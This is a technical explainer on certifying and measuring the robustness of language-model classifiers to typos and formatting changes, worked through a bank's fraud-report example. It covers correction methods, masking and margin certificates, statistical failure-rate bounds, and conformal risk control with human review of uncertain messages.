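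An adapter's effect also depends on which layers it is in. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters in different groups of layers on mathematics problems with typos and similar errors. An adapter in an early layer changed how the model processed clean text in every later layer, and the earliest adapters caused the most disruption. The deepest adapters were the safest, but even they gave only small gains over using no adapter. This is one reason to correct the logits, since no later layers remain for the correction to disturb.

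### Longer answers

Correcting two logits is no use to a system that writes whole sentences. For such tasks, Zhou and colleagues corrected the hidden state of the prompt's last token inside the network. They identified the direction in which perturbations moved it most consistently and corrected only the movement along that direction. They tested this on Qwen with text changes, using 275 examples from each of four benchmarks:

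| | Natural Questions | GSM8K | TriviaQA | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from perturbations (points) | 9.5 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 8.9 |
| Recovered at layer 0 | 105% | 63% | 88% | 123% |
| Recovered at layer 8 | 106% | 69% | 83% | 112% |
| Recovered at layer 16 | 80% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| Recovered at layer 32 | −31% | −80% | −34% | −126% |

A value above 100% means the corrected model did better on perturbed prompts than the original did on clean ones. Corrections in the early layers worked best, and the one at layer 32 made every result worse.

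Labiosa and colleagues found something similar when they copied clean hidden states into a run on misspelled text. Copying rescued the most answers in roughly the first eight layers of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Yet adapters did the most harm in the early layers that such tests had singled out. These findings may be compatible because copying a clean state removes the error exactly, while an adapter also changes text that had no error. Zhou and colleagues' correction falls somewhere between these two methods. The table covers only perturbed prompts, so it would not show any damage to clean ones.

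The GSM8K result also needs to be checked for effects of the limit on reply length. One of Labiosa and colleagues' methods appeared to raise accuracy on such problems by 7.3 points, but only because a short limit had cut off the model's reasoning and the scoring program had counted the unfinished replies as empty. When the same trained model had enough room to finish, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

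### The correction has to match the customers' errors

For a one-word answer, the bank would use the logit correction and would need altered messages that resemble those customers send. If its typo generator lowers the average gap by 0.8 but real typos lower it by only 0.3, the correction adds 0.5 too much and pushes the answers to misspelled messages towards "yes".

Zhou and colleagues did not test such a mismatch. Their test formats were new combinations of familiar features, and the same generator produced the text changes for both fitting and testing. Their text results also pool typos with invisible characters and markup, which the bank can remove. It would be safer to use pairs made from real misspelled messages and versions corrected by a person. These pairs still require no fraud labels, and each one shows the shift caused by a customer's own errors. The bank would have to collect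 new pairs and refit the correction whenever it changed its speech recognizer or its app.

Zhou and colleagues found that the hidden states for each task varied mainly along four or five directions, and they suggest that the correction works best in such simple settings. This limitation may not be a problem for the bank, because a system that sorts one kind of message into two labels is probably among the simplest.

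### How common must perturbed messages be?

Let g be the correction's gain on perturbed messages, c its cost on clean ones and q the share of messages that are perturbed. The correction raises overall accuracy if qg is greater than (1 − q)c, which means that

q > c / (c + g)

The average results for the selected tasks give these thresholds:

| Change | Model | Gain on perturbed inputs (points) | Cost on clean inputs (points) | Share that must be perturbed |
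|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 13.9 | 4.4 | 24% |
| Format | Olmo | 10.6 | 3.3 | 24% |
| Format | Qwen | 16.1 | 2.7 | 14% |
| Text | Llama | 11.1 | 13.4 | 55% |
| Text | Olmo | 11.2 | 11.4 | 50% |
| Text | Qwen | 2.3 | 1.0 | 30% |

The thresholds for format changes are low, but they matter little to a bank that keeps its template fixed. For text changes, if 30% of fraud reports contain typos, as assumed earlier, Llama's averages imply that the correction would add 3.3 points to overall accuracy through the misspelled reports and subtract 9.4 through the others, a net loss of about 6 points. With Qwen's averages, the gains and losses would roughly cancel. The threshold also varies between tasks, from zero to 94% for Llama.

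Zhou and colleagues report that combined accuracy on clean and perturbed examples improved for most tasks. However, their figures for individual tasks fit a mixture in which about 99% of the inputs are perturbed, a share that few banks see in the messages they receive. The share is apparently this high because they count each clean example once and each of its many altered versions separately.

By the bank's own numbers, the acceptable loss on clean reports is even smaller. If typos lower accuracy by only 2 points and the correction recovers 63% of that, as it did for Llama, the gain is about 1.25 points on 30% of the reports. The correction is then worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy on the clean ones by less than 0.54 points. With a flip rate of 2%, the bank would need more than 4,000 clean fraud reports to reliably detect a loss that small.

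The bank might avoid the trade-off by applying the correction only to reports that seem to contain typos. The model can compute the hidden state once and pass it through both versions of the final layer with almost no extra computation, and a spelling checker can be used to choose between the two answers. Suppose the checker flags 90% of the misspelled reports and 5% of the clean ones. With Llama's averages, the correction would then gain 3.0 points and lose 0.5, for a net gain of 2.5 points instead of a net loss of 6. Unlike a spelling corrector, this method would never turn "nto" into "to". But the clean reports flagged by mistake may be unusual in other ways, such as containing rare names, so the bank would have to measure the loss of accuracy on those reports separately.

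## What can be proved about a single input?

A correction or a vote can raise average accuracy, but the bank can't tell from an average whether a particular fraud report would keep its label if the customer had misspelled a few words. Two main kinds of certificate address this. A masking certificate guarantees that replacing up to a stated number of words cannot change the answer. A margin certificate guarantees that the answer stays correct under most random alterations of a message. The basic mathematics of both is sound, but some published results depend on shortcuts that weaken the guarantee.

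### Hiding words and taking a vote

Masking certificates are a form of randomized smoothing. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, developed a method named RanMASK. For a message of 20 words, it could work like this:

1. The program picks 14 words at random and replaces each with a blank, which leaves 6 words visible.
2. The model labels this masked copy.
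3. The program repeats both steps many times, and the label with the most votes becomes the system's answer.
4. If the winning label's share of the vote is large enough, the program certifies the answer.

To find out how large the share must be, compare the message with a changed version and blank out the same positions in both. If the blanks cover every changed word, the two masked copies are identical and get the same label. The votes can therefore differ only in copies where at least one changed word is visible. For h words, of which k stay visible and d have changed, the share of such copies is

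Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 words and 6 visible, the blanks cover a single changed word in 14/20 of the copies, so Δ is 30%. They cover two changed words in 14/20 × 13/19 = 48% of the copies, so Δ is 52%.

In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed word turns against the original answer. If that answer had a share p of the vote, it keeps at least p − Δ, and it still wins if

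p − Δ > 0.5

One changed word therefore needs a vote share above 80%. Two would need 102%, so no vote can certify them. Hiding more words makes the test easier to pass:

| Words visible out of 20 | Share needed for one change | For two changes | For three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | 80% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 78% |

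There are 38,760 ways to choose 6 visible words from 20, so Zeng and colleagues estimate p from a sample and use an exact binomial calculation to find a 95% confidence lower limit for it. If the model answers "yes" on 4,100 of 5,000 copies, the observed share is 82% and the lower limit is about 81%, which is high enough to certify the answer against one change. If it answers "yes" on 82 of 100 copies, the lower limit is only about 74%, which is too low.

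Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the answer and 5,000 more to certify it. At 46 milliseconds per call, that would take the bank more than four and a half minutes per message. The bank would also have to use the vote as its classifier, because the certificate doesn't cover the model's answer to the full text.

### What hiding words costs

A model that sees only a few words makes more mistakes. Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to label masked text. On AG News, a set of news articles averaging 43 words, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it fell from 92.4% with 20% hidden to 83.3% with 70% hidden. Training on SST2 failed with 90% hidden, because a review's verdict often depends on one or two words. Fraud reports probably have the same problem, since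 four words picked at random from a short message will often have nothing to do with fraud.

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the AG News texts against any change of five words, and more than half of the SST2 texts against any change of two. Both figures are probably one too high. With 20% of the words hidden, a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies, so no vote share would be high enough to certify even one change. Yet the published SST2 results give a median of one certified word at that setting. The pseudocode explains the discrepancy, because it increases the number of changes until the test fails and then returns the number at which it failed. If the experiments followed it, the correct medians are four for AG News and one for SST2.

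*MaskPure* (2024), which builds on RanMASK, reports a median of one certified word with only 10% of the words hidden. The formula rules out this result too.

Even so, a certificate is better evidence of robustness than a record of failed attacks. Zeng and colleagues ran an automated attack on a version that hid only 5% of the words, a level at which almost nothing can be certified. Accuracy under attack was 68.6% when the system took a majority vote and 13.2% when it averaged the logits. Voting scored higher mainly because it kept the attack program from detecting which changes were working.

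### A shortcut in the bound

The bound p − Δ is pessimistic because it counts every copy that shows a changed word as a lost vote, even though some of those copies never voted for the original answer. Zeng and colleagues prove a tighter bound, in which the original answer's vote share falls by at most βΔ. Here β is the original answer's share of the vote among copies of the unchanged message that show at least one of the positions to be changed.

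β depends on which words change, so a guarantee that covers every possible change must use the largest β. Zeng and colleagues instead averaged β over random positions, found the average was almost equal to p, and used p in place of β. For one changed word in 20, this lowers the required share from 80% to 71%.

The agreement between β and p holds for any model, so it doesn't show that the shortcut is safe. Each masked copy leaves a changed word visible for the same fraction, Δ, of all possible choices of which positions to change. Averaged over those choices, β therefore equals p exactly, but β can still differ from p for the words that matter most.

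Suppose a model answers "yes" on every copy that shows one key word and on 60% of the other copies. If each copy shows 6 of 20 words, "yes" gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the votes. The shortcut estimates that 0.72 − 0.72 × 0.3 = 50.4% would remain after any single change, which is still a majority, so the program certifies the answer. But if a replacement for the key word makes the model answer "no" on every copy that shows it, only 42% of the votes remain "yes" and the answer flips. The certificate is therefore wrong for the key word, although it is correct for the other 19.

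When the approximation fails, the certificate means only that the original answer would keep more than half of the vote on average over the positions that might change, even if the new words were as harmful as possible. That is still informative about accidental typos, which aren't aimed at the key word, but it doesn't prove that the answer would survive every change.

The bank can avoid the problem by counting the copies that both hide a given word and vote "yes". If these make up more than half of all copies, replacing that word cannot change the answer. For a 20-word input, a certificate for one change needs 20 such counts, one for each word, and a certificate for two changes needs 190, one for each pair. Each count must use a stricter confidence level to allow for the number of counts. Five changes in 43 words would require 962,598 counts, so it is simpler to set β to 1.

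### Filling in the blanks

The bank's model is not trained to read text full of blanks. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the model repair each masked copy before it votes. The model is given a few examples and fills in the blanks, but when too few words remain to guess from, the program deletes the blanks instead. Other researchers later applied this self-denoising to damaged instructions, but here the repair is part of the voting procedure.

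The proof still holds after the repair because the model sees only the masked copy. If the blanks cover every changed word, the original and changed messages produce identical masked copies, and therefore the same repairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, an early open instruction-tuned model, without retraining it. They measured certified accuracy, the share of texts that get a correct answer with a certificate of a given strength. For changes to 5% of the words, it was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. A follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), also reports higher certified accuracy than RanMASK at every level tested. Zhang and colleagues refer to RanMASK's pseudocode for the certification, so their figures may also be too high, though the comparison is probably still fair. Self-denoising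 also takes longer, because the model has to write out a whole text for each copy before labelling it.

### CluCERT

In *CluCERT*, first posted in December 2025, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) aim for larger certificates with less computation. A language model first ranks the input's words by importance, and the program discards the least important ones. It then fills the blanks with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and other word lists, without calling the model. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning and counts only the largest group's votes.

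Using GPT-3.5 as the model and 1,000 copies per input, Wang and colleagues report that generating the copies was about 6.8 times as fast as with self-denoising. They also report larger average certificates, in numbers of changed words:

| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
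| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's theorem multiplies Δ by a factor γ, the highest probability, over all inputs and changes, that a visible change alters the label of a copy. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, that probability is 0 or 1 for each copy, so γ is 1 unless no change ever matters. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace γ with p, assuming that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of how the model labels it. RanMASK uses the same shortcut, which fails for the same key words.

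If that were the only problem, the bank could set γ to 1 and accept smaller certificates. But three other steps seem to conflict with the proof:

- **Synonyms.** To look up a synonym, the program has to know the hidden word. If a typo turns "stole" into "stale", the program might fill the blank with "robbed" in one version and "musty" in the other. The copies then differ even though the blank covered the change, and Δ no longer limits how many votes can move.
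- **Grouping.** The proof assumes that the choice of copies doesn't depend on the input. Which copies end up in the largest group does depend on it, so a changed message may have a different set of voters.
- **Discarded words.** The certificate counts changes to the shortened text. One changed word in the customer's message could alter the ranking and so change several words of the shortened text.

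The results on GSM8K's math problems also suggest that the certificates do not mean what the theorem states. An average of 1.16 is possible only if many problems have a certificate for at least one arbitrary replacement, which would include replacing "48" with "50", a change that normally alters the correct answer. It is safer to read these figures as a measure of stability when words are replaced with synonyms.

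### When a stable answer is the wrong one

Even a flawless masking certificate can guarantee too much stability, because it also covers replacements that change the correct label, such as replacing "not" with "just" in the bank's fraud message. The lack of a certificate for a message like that isn't a flaw in the system.

One remedy is to certify only replacements that preserve meaning. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier method, SAFER, which certifies replacements from a list of synonyms. They consider this restriction unrealistic because an attacker can use words that aren't on the list. The bank's customers aren't attackers, so a list might suit the bank better, but it would need to include likely misspellings as well as synonyms.

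The masking formula also requires both versions to have the same number of words. A misspelled word counts as one replacement, however bad the misspelling. The formula does not cover joined words such as "notmake" or an extra sentence at the start.

### Robustness radii

Zhou and colleagues proposed subtracting the average shift that perturbations cause, and they use the statistics of those shifts to derive certificates for random changes. The simplest is a robustness radius, ε, which bounds how far a value inside the model may move. A smaller radius is better, unlike a masking certificate, which should be large because it counts the changed words the answer can withstand.

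Take m inputs and alter each one at random. With probability at least 1 − φ, the value moves by no more than ε on any of them, where ε is either of these:

ε = B + cL√(2n ln(2m/φ))

ε = B + √(Vm/φ)

In both formulas, B is an upper limit on the size of the average shift for any of the inputs. The first formula comes from McDiarmid's inequality. In it, n is the number of values the perturbation alters, c is the most it can alter any one of them, and L is the most the output can move per unit of change in the input. Besides B, the second formula uses only V, an upper limit on the variance of the shifts. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which states that the probability of a random quantity lying t or more standard deviations from its average is at most 1/t².

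With 70 inputs and φ = 0.05, the variance term is √(70/0.05) = √1,400, or about 37 standard deviations. It is this large because Chebyshev's inequality covers every possible distribution and because the calculation divides the 5% failure probability among 70 inputs. If the shifts followed a normal distribution, 3.4 standard deviations would be enough.

In an earlier example, typos lowered the bank's margins by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The radius is 3.9 for a single such message and 0.3 + 37.4 × 0.8 = 30.2 for 70 of them, ten times a comfortable margin of 3. Removing the whole average shift would reduce the 70-message radius only to 29.9. A correction that depends on the message can do more, because it may also reduce the variance. Zhou and colleagues report that their correction shrank the variance-based radius by 46% to 84% on average, depending on the model and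 the kind of change.

McDiarmid's version grows more slowly as inputs are added. With 4,096 hidden values, its second term is 255 times cL for 70 inputs and 321 times cL for 7,000, while the Chebyshev term grows tenfold. But McDiarmid's version assumes that the hidden values change independently, and a single typo can change thousands of them together.

Zhou and colleagues extend their results to dependent changes by comparing the real perturbations with a uniform distribution. The comparison requires that no single point has a positive probability. Text doesn't meet that condition, because a typo generator produces a countable set of distinct texts, each with its own probability. The bank can avoid this step by applying Chebyshev's inequality directly to the shifts in its own margins.

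### Margin certificates

A radius limits movement but doesn't reveal whether the answer flips, which depends on the margin. Zhou and colleagues therefore certify an input if its clean margin is large enough:

clean margin > −(average shift) + allowance

When this condition holds, a randomly altered version of the input gets the correct answer with probability at least 1 − φ. In their simplest forms, the two main allowances are

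Hoeffding: r√(2 ln(1/φ))

Chebyshev: σ/√φ

where r is half the distance between the smallest and largest possible shifts and σ is the standard deviation of the shifts. (Zhou and colleagues divide each margin by the length of a weight vector, which changes the scale but not the sign.)

Suppose typos shift a message's margin by −0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and extremes of −4.3 and +3.7. For φ = 0.1, the Chebyshev version requires a clean margin of 0.3 + 0.8/√0.1 = 2.8, so a message with a margin of 3 passes. Subtracting the average shift would lower the requirement to 2.5. The Hoeffding version requires 0.3 + 4 × 2.15 = 8.9, although a margin of 4.4 would stay positive after the worst shift.

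This holds beyond the example. At φ = 0.1, the Hoeffding allowance is at least 2.15 times r, but the worst shift can be at most 2r below the average. The Hoeffding version therefore certifies only inputs that no shift within the range could flip, and the bank could establish that from the range alone.

### How many inputs pass

Zhou and colleagues calculated both versions on 70 test examples per task, before and after applying their correction. The table gives the average percentage of examples certified at φ = 0.1, and a population guarantee that the next paragraphs explain.

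| Change | Model | Certified, Chebyshev | Certified, Hoeffding | Population guarantee, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 → 17 | 0 → 7 | 0.4 → 8 |
| Format | Olmo 3 7B | 9 → 36 | 4 → 17 | 4 → 23 |
| Format | Qwen3 8B | 9 → 56 | 0 → 27 | 2 → 38 |
| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21 → 30 | 5 → 6 | 9 → 16 |
| Text | Olmo 3 7B | 9 → 14 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 5 |
| Text | Qwen3 8B | 32 → 64 | 12 → 31 | 19 → 43 |

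The correction helps most where it removes a consistent shift, as it does for Qwen under format changes. Across those five tasks, the percentage of examples certified for Qwen after the correction ranged from 3% to 94%. On a story-completion task, the correction raised Llama's accuracy on reformatted prompts by 25 points but cut the percentage certified from 19% to 3%. It moved many margins from just below zero to just above it, which is enough for a correct answer but not for a certificate.

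The certificates were reliable on new altered copies made by the same generator. In every task, balanced accuracy on altered copies of inputs certified by the Chebyshev version was at least 91.9%, and usually close to 100%. The certificates were also very conservative. Before the correction, Qwen had no certified examples when choosing story titles under format changes, even though its accuracy on that task was 92%.

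Unlike the masking method, this one does not account for sampling error. Zhou and colleagues estimate the range of shifts from half of the altered copies and treat the estimates as exact. Those copies might not include a rare typo that shifts the margin much further.

The population guarantee extends the result to new inputs of the same kind. If s of m examples have a certificate, then with probability at least 1 − ψ over the choice of examples, the rate of correct answers on altered inputs is at least

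(1 − φ) × (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)))

or zero if the bracket is negative. With m = 70 and ψ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is 16 percentage points. Even if every example had a certificate, the guarantee could not exceed 75%. With 1,000 examples, the limit would be 86%.

Qwen's guaranteed accuracy of 38% under format changes is therefore weak. The model's measured accuracy on those altered prompts was about 94% after the correction, and guessing would achieve 50% on a task with two balanced labels. The formula counts every input without a certificate as a failure, although the model answers most of them correctly. The bank could get a much tighter bound by counting correct answers on a random sample of altered messages.

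### Which certificate fits the bank?

| | Masking certificate | Margin certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Any replacement of up to d words, however harmful | Random changes like those in the calibration sample |
| What it guarantees | The vote gives the same answer | At least 90% of altered versions get the correct answer |
| Cost at 46 ms per call | About 6,000 calls per message, or 4.6 minutes | About 200 calls per test message, or 9 seconds, and none extra in use |
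| Access needed | The model's answers | Logits, and the weights if the bank corrects the shift |
| Correct label | Needed only to show that the stable answer is right | Needed |
| Clean input | Not needed | Needed |

The last two rows matter most once the system is running. When a customer sends a misspelled message, the bank doesn't know the correct label or the message the customer meant to type. It can't calculate a margin certificate for that message, because the clean margin is unknown. A masking certificate works in both directions. If the misspelled message has a valid certificate for two changes and the customer misspelled at most two words, the intended message would have received the same answer, though the bank still wouldn't know whether that answer is correct.

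On test messages, the bank has both the label and a clean version, so a margin certificate can guarantee correct answers. If no label is available, the bank can use the model's answer to the clean message instead, but the certificate then guarantees only that the answer stays the same. The calculation also identifies test messages with too little margin for the typos they are likely to contain. People could examine those messages for a common pattern, such as short reports that never use the word "fraud".

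## What failure rate can a deployer promise?

With only 70 test messages, the margin method could not guarantee more than 75% accuracy, however well the model did. The bank can promise much higher accuracy by drawing a random sample of messages and counting the failures. This method needs only the system's answers, so it works for any model, including a hosted one whose internals the bank can't see.

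### No failures in 300 messages

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of all messages of a given kind that the system gets wrong. If the bank draws n messages independently, the chance that the system gets every one right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 2%, 300 correct answers in a row would have a probability of only 0.2%. At 1%, the probability is 4.9%. After a test of 300 messages with no failures, the bank can rule out every rate that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is

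p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

so the bank can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If many banks used this method, at most 5% of them would state a bound below their system's true rate.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, apply this rule to a method that never exceeded its error limit in 500 trials. Its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

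### When the test finds failures

The Clopper–Pearson method applies the same reasoning to any number of failures. If k of n messages fail, the upper bound U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

U is also the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most spreadsheets can calculate. For 1,000 messages, the results are:

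| Failures | Measured rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.89% |

A full Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower limit and allows 2.5% for error on each side. For 20 failures, it runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. The bank is promising only an upper limit, so it can put the whole 5% on that side and state 2.9%.

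The bank has to choose the number of test messages in advance, because a tester who keeps adding messages until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck. If the bank finds one failure and fixes its cause, it can't then report zero failures, because the repaired system is a new system and needs new test messages.

### Copies of one message

Altered copies make a test look much larger than it is. Suppose the bank takes 70 messages, makes 200 misspelled copies of each and finds no failures. If the bank treats the 14,000 answers as independent, it gets an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure rate. But the model will handle nearly all copies of an easy message correctly, so most of them add little information.

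Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two copies of the same message. With n messages and m copies of each, the average result is about as precise as one from

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, this is 14,000/100.5, or about 139, and the bound rises to 2.1%. Even unlimited copies would be worth only 140 trials.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The correlation equals the share of variance that comes from differences between messages, and that share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models in *Brittlebench*.

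The figure of 139 is still only an approximation, because the bank can't estimate ρ from a test without failures. If the system's rare failures affect every copy of a message, ρ is 1, the test is equivalent to only 70 trials, and the bound is 4.2%. The bank can avoid estimating ρ by using one randomly chosen copy of each message, or by treating the share of failed copies as a single result between 0 and 1 for each message. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses an inequality that covers such results. If an average of 2% of the copies fail over 1,000 messages, the upper bound from this inequality is about 3.1%.

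Repeated runs of one wording are an even poorer substitute for new messages. Faghih and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of 0.7 and compared five answers to one wording with one answer to each of five wordings. The chance that all five answers were correct was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower with different wordings. The 500 trials of Salem and colleagues have a similar problem because they are random splits of the same 1,172 questions. The 0.6% therefore describes new splits of those questions, not new questions.

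### The best of 20 templates

Suppose the bank tests 20 templates on the same 300 messages and picks one that made no errors. If every template has a true failure rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of making no errors. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one template makes no errors would be 63%. The usual bound would therefore be slightly too low for the chosen template well over half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

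The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% among the 20 templates, which leaves 0.25% for each. The bound becomes

1 − 0.0025^(1/300) = 2.0%

or twice the uncorrected value. It holds however the results for different templates are related.

If the bank uses separate messages to choose the template, the bound stays at 1% with no loss of confidence. If it also wants a reserve template, it can use fixed-sequence testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend when some candidates look more promising beforehand. The bank ranks the templates using other data, then tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level. It must stop at the first template that fails, even if a later one would have passed.

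### Passing uncertain messages to a person

If the failure rate is too high, the bank can let the system abstain by passing uncertain messages to a person. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" already provides a measure of uncertainty. The bank could automatically file a message in the ordinary queue only if the logit for "no" exceeds the logit for "yes" by more than a threshold t, and have a person read the messages where it leads by less.

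Two methods choose such a threshold from a calibration set, and they promise different things. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit an average loss. Here the loss is 1 if the system files a fraud report in the ordinary queue and 0 otherwise. With k missed reports among n, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next report will be a miss.

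For each threshold, Learn-then-Test tests the hypothesis that the true miss rate exceeds α. The bank calculates the probability of k or fewer misses if the true rate were α. If this probability is below δ, with a correction for testing several thresholds, the bank rejects the hypothesis and accepts the threshold.

| | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The expected loss on the next message is at most α | With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold has a true rate of at most α |
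| What it averages over | Calibration samples and future messages together | Future messages, for the one calibration sample the bank drew |
| Condition on the loss | It must never rise when the threshold gets stricter | None |
| Misses allowed in 1,000 reports, α = 1% | 9 | 4, with δ = 5% |

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also stresses that the guarantee from conformal risk control averages over the calibration data. If a bank calibrates only once and takes the loosest threshold with nine misses, there is about a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 1.6%. Under Learn-then-Test, the chance of exceeding 1% is at most 5%. A promise to a regulator about one system therefore needs Learn-then-Test, while conformal risk control would suit a company that calibrates hundreds of systems and cares about their average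 miss rate.

Either method can also cover altered copies. The bank counts a report as missed if the system misses any of its five variants, so the guarantee limits the share of reports with at least one missed variant. This rule is stricter than averaging over variants and doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

### The error rate among answered messages

A deployer may prefer to promise that at most 10% of the answers the system gives are wrong. This rate is harder to control because a looser threshold can raise or lower it, depending on how many of the extra answers are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can move in either direction like this.

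Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found such a failure in an earlier method, which scans all thresholds and keeps the loosest one that meets the target on the calibration set. In an artificial example with 25 calibration points, the true error rate, calculated exactly, was 20.8% against a target of 20%. The excess is small, but it shows that the method doesn't guarantee the target.

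Learn-then-Test covers this rate by counting errors only among the answered messages and using the exact binomial probability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the method to be stable, meaning that removing one calibration example has little effect on the result. Wang and colleagues build on this idea by starting from a threshold already shown to be safe and calculating how far they can loosen it.

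Their tests with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models show how many answers can be lost to such caution. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 32B answered almost every question with an error rate of 16%, already below the 20% target. Their best method still withheld 22% of the answers, and the rest had an error rate of 7.8%. On TriviaQA, a harder set, it let Qwen2.5 7B answer just 0.4% of the questions. Learn-then-Test kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons, so the bank has little reason to choose the newer method.

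No method can avoid a certain amount of abstention. If the model is wrong on a share μ of all messages and abstains on a share a, the best it can do is abstain only on wrong answers. The remaining error rate is then (μ − a)/(1 − a), which is at most α only if

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this limit to Kotte. Salem and colleagues' results with a 10% target on ARC-Challenge show how far real models are from it:

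| Model | Error, all answered (%) | Error with abstention (%) | Abstained (%) | Least possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 6.7 | 30.5 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.3 | 5.4 | 70.6 | 13.7 |

Gemma abstained on 71% of the questions because its confidence score didn't predict well which answers were wrong. The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but people then have to handle more of the questions.

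The measured error exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the trials, although the method was supposed to allow 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sets. That is unlikely, since the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any sample size. They also took the loosest of 100 thresholds that passed, without correcting for the search, which is the template mistake again. In addition, they counted a violation whenever the error in the test half exceeded 10%, and this can happen by chance even if the true rate is lower. (They call the method conformal risk control, but it is closer to Learn-then-Test without the correction.)

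### When flips are a useful warning

The system can also abstain when its answer changes between variants of the same message. For hosted models that return only a label, Kolbeinsson and colleagues used the flip rate as a stand-in for uncertainty, and they suggest that stability could help decide when to abstain. What flips add is less clear when probabilities are available. For MedGemma 4B, an open medical model, the researchers compared each answer's stability under three rewordings of the prompt with its probability margin. The rank correlation was only 0.20 and might have been due to chance (p = 0.056). Flips may contain information that the margin lacks, or three rewordings may be too few to measure stability well.

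Flips can reveal that a model's answer to one wording differs from its answers to most others. On 11% of MMLU questions, the median model that Faghih and colleagues tested was right on the original wording but wrong on most of the others, or the reverse. But flips can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model misses a fraud report in every version, its answer never flips, and the system would file the report with full confidence.

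With three variants, the flip rate also has only four possible values, so the bank can't finely adjust a threshold on it, and each message takes three extra model calls. A bank that can read logits should start with the margin, then test on messages outside the calibration set whether adding the flip rate leaves fewer messages for people to read at the same miss rate. If it does, the flip rate is worth the extra calls. The bank must decide this before it looks at the calibration set.

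### Why the promise covers only messages like those sampled

All of these calculations assume that future messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. If the distribution changes, a larger test sample doesn't help, because it only measures the old failure rate more precisely. Salem and colleagues report that a shift in the mix of question groups made a single threshold exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

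Reweighting can repair a change in the mix. Suppose a test of 1,000 messages included 900 typed ones with 9 failures and 100 scanned ones with 8, for an overall rate of 1.7%. If scanned messages rise from 10% to 30% of the total, each scanned test message should count 3 times and each typed one 0.78 times. The estimated failure rate is then

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.1%

The uneven weights reduce precision, and the test is now worth about 690 equally weighted messages.

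Conformal risk control has a version with weights. If w_i is the weight of calibration message i, L_i its loss and w the weight of the new message, the threshold must satisfy

(Σ w_i L_i + w) / (Σ w_i + w) ≤ α

The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the relation between text and label stays the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating unknown weights with a classifier that separates old messages from new ones, but leave a full study of that approach to later work.

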